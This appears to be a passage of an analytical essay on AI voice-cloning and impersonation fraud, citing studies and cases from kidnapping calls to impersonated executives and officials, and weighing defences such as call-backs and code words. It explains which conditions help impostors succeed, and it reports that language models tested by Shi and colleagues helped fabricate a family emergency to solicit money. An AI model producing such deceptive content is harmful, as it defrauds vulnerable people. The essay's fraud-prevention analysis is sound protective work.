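What the attacker can still choose is how much of the imitation she gets to examine. Suppose Ruth's sister has a 20% chance of noticing something decisive in every ten seconds of conversation. A ten-second clip then fails 20% of the time, but a three-minute call fails with probability

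1 − 0.8¹⁸ ≈ 0.98.

An imitation that would fail over dinner may pass in a short, alarming call, even if the voice is equally good in both. A bad line hides detail, a text message removes the voice, and a frightened person pays less attention to what remains. The chance of noticing a mistake would not stay constant during a conversation, because one odd remark makes people listen harder for the next.

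### Staged calls between relatives and friends

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) comes closest to testing this directly. The researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends. One person in each pair volunteered to have their voice cloned, and the other received a staged scam call in that voice, which appeared to come from a number they trusted. The researchers then looked for recurring themes in how the 14 participants described the experience.

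They found a familiar voice combined with a trusted number highly persuasive. Both the people who took the calls and the people whose voices the researchers had cloned thought the fraud would work especially well in a family emergency, such as a kidnapped child, an arrested grandchild or a car accident. The only immediate defence they could see was a code word agreed in advance.

The study is most useful for these reactions, because seven calls are too few to establish a success rate. Even if all seven recipients had complied, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 59% to 100%. People who volunteer for such a study, and whose friends also volunteer, may also differ from the rest of the public.

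The study also cannot separate the effect of the voice from that of the phone number, because the two were used together. The number probably matters a good deal. In an experiment with 3,000 people, *Users really do answer telephone scams* (2019) found that a faked caller ID significantly increased the disclosure of Social Security numbers. To separate the two effects, researchers could randomly assign people to hear either a clone of a friend's voice or an unrelated voice, from either a trusted number or an unknown one. They would need about 100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 60% compliance.

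Nobody has run that experiment. In her CREST article about her tests with celebrity voices, McVean says the next step in her research is to test the voices of family and friends.

### A few seconds of crying

In real calls, an impostor may need to say very little to fool a close relative. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a call that Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in Martinez, California, received one morning in May 2026. A man told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. He played what sounded like the daughter in a panic, saying she was scared and loved her mother, and then cut her off. Del Mastro followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several locations. When she could not find her daughter at the grocery store where the supposed kidnappers had promised to release her,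 she called her daughter, who had been at work the whole time.

The voice, the demand and the unknown number did not alert Del Mastro to the fraud. The man did the talking, so the supposed daughter never had to answer a question. Del Mastro had known her daughter's voice for 37 years, but she had probably seldom heard her in terror as an adult, so she had little to compare the recording with. The police are still investigating, and nothing in her account rules out a recording of another woman in distress.

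The caller also kept her from checking by asking whether anyone was with her, telling her not to speak and hurrying her out of the house. A call to her daughter ended the fraud in the fifth hour, and would have ended it in the first minute.

Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* describes a similar call to Jennifer DeStefano about her 15-year-old daughter. She too believed the voice completely. The scam failed when she learned that her daughter was safe on a ski trip, so once again a fact from outside the call exposed it.

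Such calls can make money even if most parents hang up. Suppose one call in 50 succeeds like the one to Del Mastro, and each failure takes five minutes. The 49 failures then take about four hours and the success takes five hours, so the caller makes roughly $600 an hour before other costs.

Attackers rarely have trouble copying a voice. Arshad cites a Consumer Reports assessment from March 2025 in which four of six cloning products let researchers copy a voice from publicly available audio, requiring at most a ticked box as proof of consent. The copy doesn't have to be very good either. Trend Micro's *AI Voice Cloning* (2026) reports that these scams succeed even when the accent is wrong and the story has gaps, although Trend Micro sells fraud protection and has a reason to stress the danger.

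A good imitation of a voice can also fail because the circumstances don't fit. TechRadar's *‘It 100% sounded just like her’* quotes a man whose wife seemed to phone him, saying she had forgotten her wallet and needed a credit card number to pay for petrol. His wife was at home with him, and she drives an electric car. He noticed an odd cadence but thought he would have believed the call if she had been out and the request had not been for petrol. The account is an unverified social media post, but it illustrates how a listener can notice something wrong with a voice, accept it anyway, and recognise the fraud only from the situation and the request.

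### "Hi Mum"

One British fraud requires almost no imitation. The attacker texts "mum" or "dad", posing as a child who has broken or lost a phone and is using a new number. After some conversation, the attacker asks for help with a payment. The attacker does not need to know the child's name, because the parent supplies it.

City AM's *Gone smishing* describes an impostor who posed as the writer and exchanged messages with the writer's parents for days before the writer found out. The first message read "Hi mum it's me". When the mother asked who was writing, the impostor answered "Your oldest child", which fits someone in every family with children. The exchange later included heart emojis and follow-up messages whenever the impostor was slow to reply. The writer then had some trouble persuading the parents that the phone was not broken and the number had not changed.

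These parents knew their children well, but the messages contained little they could check against that knowledge. The story about a broken phone explained the unknown number and discouraged them from calling the old one. Once they accepted it, they had no reason to study how their child was writing. The friends trying to detect imitations in the chat experiments knew they might be talking to a machine, but they were still often wrong.

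For *'Hey mum, I dropped my phone down the toilet'* (2025), Agarwal, Harvey and colleagues posed as parents and replied to suspected fraudsters. Over three months, the fraudsters asked them for more than £577,000 in 711 interactions, or about £810 per interaction. These sums were demanded from researchers, so they do not measure what real parents paid. The fraudsters relied mainly on the victim's kindness and on distraction, and to a lesser extent on time pressure, none of which depends on resembling the child.

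The same conversations revealed 582 different mule accounts, or about four for every five conversations. Fraudsters use these bank accounts to receive and pass on stolen money. Researchers who pose as parents can therefore cause fraudsters to lose accounts, as software decoys can.

It is hard to tell how common the fraud is. Ramsey's *Notorious 'Hi Mum and Dad' scam spreads from WhatsApp to text message* cites an early count of 1,235 reports to Action Fraud, then the national reporting centre, of criminals posing as loved ones on WhatsApp. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025), which analyses texts that British mobile users reported as spam, counts 6,604 messages of this kind, compared with 34,863 in which a stranger pretends to have the wrong number. Mobile networks block "Hi Mum" texts, which partly explains the lower figure.

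Language models could add the personal details that these messages lack. Shi and colleagues found that every model they tested eventually helped fabricate an emergency to ask for money. In one example, a model with access to a person's past messages told that person's mother about a car crash, a concussion and medical bills, and apologised about the car, which the parents had recently helped to buy. The researchers did not test whether real parents would pay. Such details would make the story more convincing, but each one would also give a parent something to check, unlike a generic phrase such as "your oldest child".

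### What gave other impostors away

Several attempts to deceive people who worked with the imitated person failed, for different reasons. In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages about a confidential acquisition that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) reports that the messages came from an unfamiliar number with a different profile picture. A call followed, in a voice that closely imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent. The caller said he was using another phone because the matter was secret, and asked for a currency hedge, a deal to protect against changes in exchange rates.

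The executive noticed slight mechanical intonations in the voice only after the channel and the request had raised suspicion. The executive then asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up, which confirmed the suspicion. If Vigna had recommended the book in writing, an attacker who had read his correspondence with the executive could have answered.

In 2024, dozens of employees at Wiz, an American-Israeli cybersecurity company, received a voice message that imitated the chief executive, Assaf Rappaport, and aimed to steal their login details. Shibu reports in *Hackers Targeted a $12 Billion Cybersecurity Company With a Deepfake* that the attackers had built the clone from a speech. The employees recognized the fake because Rappaport, who is anxious about public speaking, sounds different in daily life. A stranger who had watched the same speech might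 not have noticed any difference.

The number of recipients also worked against the attackers. If each of 40 colleagues had a 10% chance of noticing the fake and warning the others, the chance of at least one warning would be over 98%. But the warning had to arrive before any employee handed over a password, because one password could have been enough.

In May 2025, American senators, governors and business leaders reported messages and calls from someone impersonating Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. The impostor seems to have obtained the contacts from her personal phone. According to SecurityWeek's *US Government Is Investigating Messages Impersonating Trump’s Chief of Staff, Susie Wiles*, some recipients heard a voice that sounded like hers, and some at first thought the texts were official requests.

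This impostor's questions, writing style and phone number gave the impersonation away, but the voice did not. Krebs on Security (2025) quotes the Wall Street Journal's account, in which the impostor asked questions about President Trump that Wiles should have been able to answer herself, and in one case requested a cash transfer. Many of the texts had broken grammar and were more formal than hers, and they came from a different number. The stolen contacts let the impostor reach people who knew Wiles, but did not provide the knowledge needed to talk to them as she would.

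In 2024 an employee of LastPass, which makes a password manager, received calls, texts and at least one voicemail in a cloned voice, all from someone posing as the chief executive. SecurityWeek reports that the urgency and the contact outside working hours made the employee suspicious, and he or she ignored the messages and reported them. The employee did not need to judge the voice, because the channel and the manner of the request were suspicious enough.

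These cases cannot show how often close colleagues detect an impostor, because companies that lose money to an attack may be less willing to discuss it publicly than companies that foil one.

### When knowing the voice helps the impostor

Recognising a familiar voice can also make a victim confident enough to pay. Toptal, a company that supplies freelance staff, describes a fraud in which a chief executive trusted a caller because he recognised a colleague's German accent and speech rhythm, and quickly transferred the money. When the fraudsters called again a few hours later, he detected the fraud because the call came from an unknown location.

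People may be most vulnerable to deepfake fraud when they know the imitated person moderately well, as with a former classmate, a distant relative or a co-worker. Zhang, Xian and Schaub (2025) reached this conclusion in *Experiencing Deceptive AI* after interviewing seven people who had encountered such fraud, directly or through others. Close relatives could spot the imitation, and people with only a distant connection had little inclination to send money. One participant said she could immediately tell that a video of her sister was fake.

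One would expect this if the chance of acceptance falls with closeness while the willingness to help rises, since the attacker's income depends on the product of the two. But seven self-reported accounts are not enough to show the degree of closeness at which that income is highest. The interviews probably make close relatives, including mothers like Del Mastro and DeStefano, look harder to fool than they are, because a person who never discovered that a message from her sister was fake could not have described it to the researchers.

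### A genuine account instead of a good imitation

An attacker who takes over the impersonated person's real account may hardly need to resemble her. People usually identify the sender of a message by the name and number on the screen, and assume the name is right as they read.

A clue such as the flat tone in the earlier example therefore counts for less when the message comes from a known account. Suppose the tone is again three times as common in fakes. If half of all urgent requests for money from unknown numbers are fraudulent, a flat tone raises the probability of fraud from 50% to 75%. If only one in 100 such requests from a known account is fraudulent, the same tone raises the probability from 1% to about 3%. The hijacked account protects the impostor more than a considerable improvement in the voice would.

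A compromised account may also contain the knowledge the attacker lacks. Old messages show what the two people have discussed and how the imitated person writes to this particular reader, so the attacker can avoid using a style she keeps for someone else. If the victim tries to confirm the request by replying in the same conversation, the attacker answers.

Fraudsters have already combined stolen logins with cloned voices. Toptal cites an FBI warning from early 2022 about attackers who took over an executive's account, invited employees to a virtual meeting and spoke in a cloned voice while claiming that the video was not working. They then asked for restricted information or an urgent transfer. Because the login was genuine, the call appeared to come from the executive, and the supposed video fault kept employees from seeing the caller's face.

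Attackers can use impersonation to get such an account. In May 2025 the FBI warned that people posing as senior American officials were using texts and AI-generated voice messages to build rapport before trying to get into personal accounts. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), published that December, adds that the victims include officials' relatives and personal acquaintances. A moderately good imitation that deceives one acquaintance could give the attacker a genuine account from which to approach closer associates.

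A stolen account usually gives the attacker only a temporary advantage, because the owner may discover she is locked out, see messages she did not write, or meet the victim in person. A stolen account is therefore best suited to a single urgent request.

### Why long relationships are harder

Keeping up an imitation for weeks or months requires knowledge that the attacker can't collect once and reuse. Ruth's sister expects her to remember yesterday's conversation, react to news about their father and know whether she is coming on Sunday. If an impostor has a 98% chance of getting through each exchange undetected, he has about a 2% chance of getting through 200. If the chance per exchange is 99.9%, he has about an 82% chance of getting through all 200.

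Most mistakes don't expose the attacker. People forgive forgetfulness, as the volunteers in the romance-scam experiment did with a new acquaintance. But a sister has known the real person's memory and habits for decades, and she can learn the truth in other ways, such as from a cousin who saw Ruth that morning.

The man who emailed his dead wife's family in her name for almost three years had unusual advantages. He had lived with her and controlled her email account, and their travels explained why nobody saw her. A stranger would have to learn much of what he already knew, then keep the story of her life consistent with whatever her relatives could find out. Software that can search years of messages makes the learning much easier, but it can do only part of the work of keeping the story consistent, because much of what people know about one another never enters a message.

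### Checks that do not depend on resemblance

The obvious defence is an independent check, such as a call-back, a code word or a second person's approval, but it works only if someone carries it out.

LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, held focus groups with 37 residents of an independent living facility, aged 70 to 94. Many said they already called family members to confirm suspicious information, and many had agreed on code words. One woman had recently received a call from someone claiming to be her grandson. He hung up when she asked which of her three grandsons he was. Others let unknown callers leave a message, but had missed important information that way, such as urgent medical notifications.

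Some participants pointed out that a call-back doesn't help if they can't reach the relative at once. They thought of shared knowledge as strong protection, but LaRubbio and colleagues note that it helps only someone who has begun to suspect the caller. The chance that a check stops the fraud is roughly

a·b·c,

where a is the chance that the victim thinks of checking, b the chance that she can complete the check, and c the chance that she believes the result. If these are 30%, 80% and 95%, the check stops only 23% of frauds. If a rule makes the check automatic, so that a is 100%, it stops 76%.

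Researchers have hardly measured how often people check under stress. The residents described their habits, or what they expected to do, in a calm discussion of about an hour. DeStefano told a Senate subcommittee how unnatural it is to stop a loved one in despair and ask for proof of identity. Del Mastro had a free and conclusive check available for five hours and used it only when the kidnappers didn't keep their promise. Two mothers' experiences aren't enough to estimate a rate, but they suggest that the first step, checking at all, is the weakest.

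Even a correct warning may not persuade the victim. One of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed refused to believe a friend who said a suspicious video of her was fake, and the disagreement ended the friendship.

Each check also has its own weakness:

- **Call-backs** work well if the victim uses a number she already had. They fail when the imitated person is on a flight or in a meeting, and an attacker may choose such a moment deliberately. No answer is then weak evidence of an emergency, though it can feel like proof.
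- **Code words** work even when the imitated person can't be reached on another line. But a family that sends the word by text may reveal it to anyone who takes over an account, and a genuinely injured child may forget it.
- **Second approvers** do not have to notice anything odd if company rules send them every large payment. A second department saved the New York investment firm in the alleged chief-executive scheme. The protection disappears if the second person approves simply because the first one sounds sure.

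Families rarely have anything like a second approver. A bank can partly fill that role by delaying an unusual transfer, which gives the customer time to reach the relative and makes a frightening call somewhat less effective.

### The valuable attacks that familiarity still blocks

Familiarity protects least against a single urgent request that one person can satisfy alone. It protects much more when the attacker wants a large, unusual favour from someone who speaks to the imitated person every day. The Ferrari executive could compare the proposed deal with what he or she knew of the company's plans, and could ask about a recent private conversation. The private bank that transferred $108 million to fraudsters who imitated a law partner's voice may be an exception, if the banker knew the partner well.

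An impostor who wants secrets from a close associate also has to ask for them, and the questions can reveal that he doesn't know what the imitated person knows. Some of the lawmakers caught the person impersonating Susie Wiles this way, because they knew she already had the answers to questions the impostor asked about the president. A clerk would see nothing strange in such questions from a chief of staff.

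The hardest attack is to impersonate someone in an ongoing working relationship, for example by posing as a chief executive and directing their deputy through months of negotiations. The impostor would have to remember every previous decision, respond sensibly to new ones and explain why the deputy never meets the chief executive in person. A hijacked account would help with remembering past decisions, but the real chief executive would still be coming to the office.
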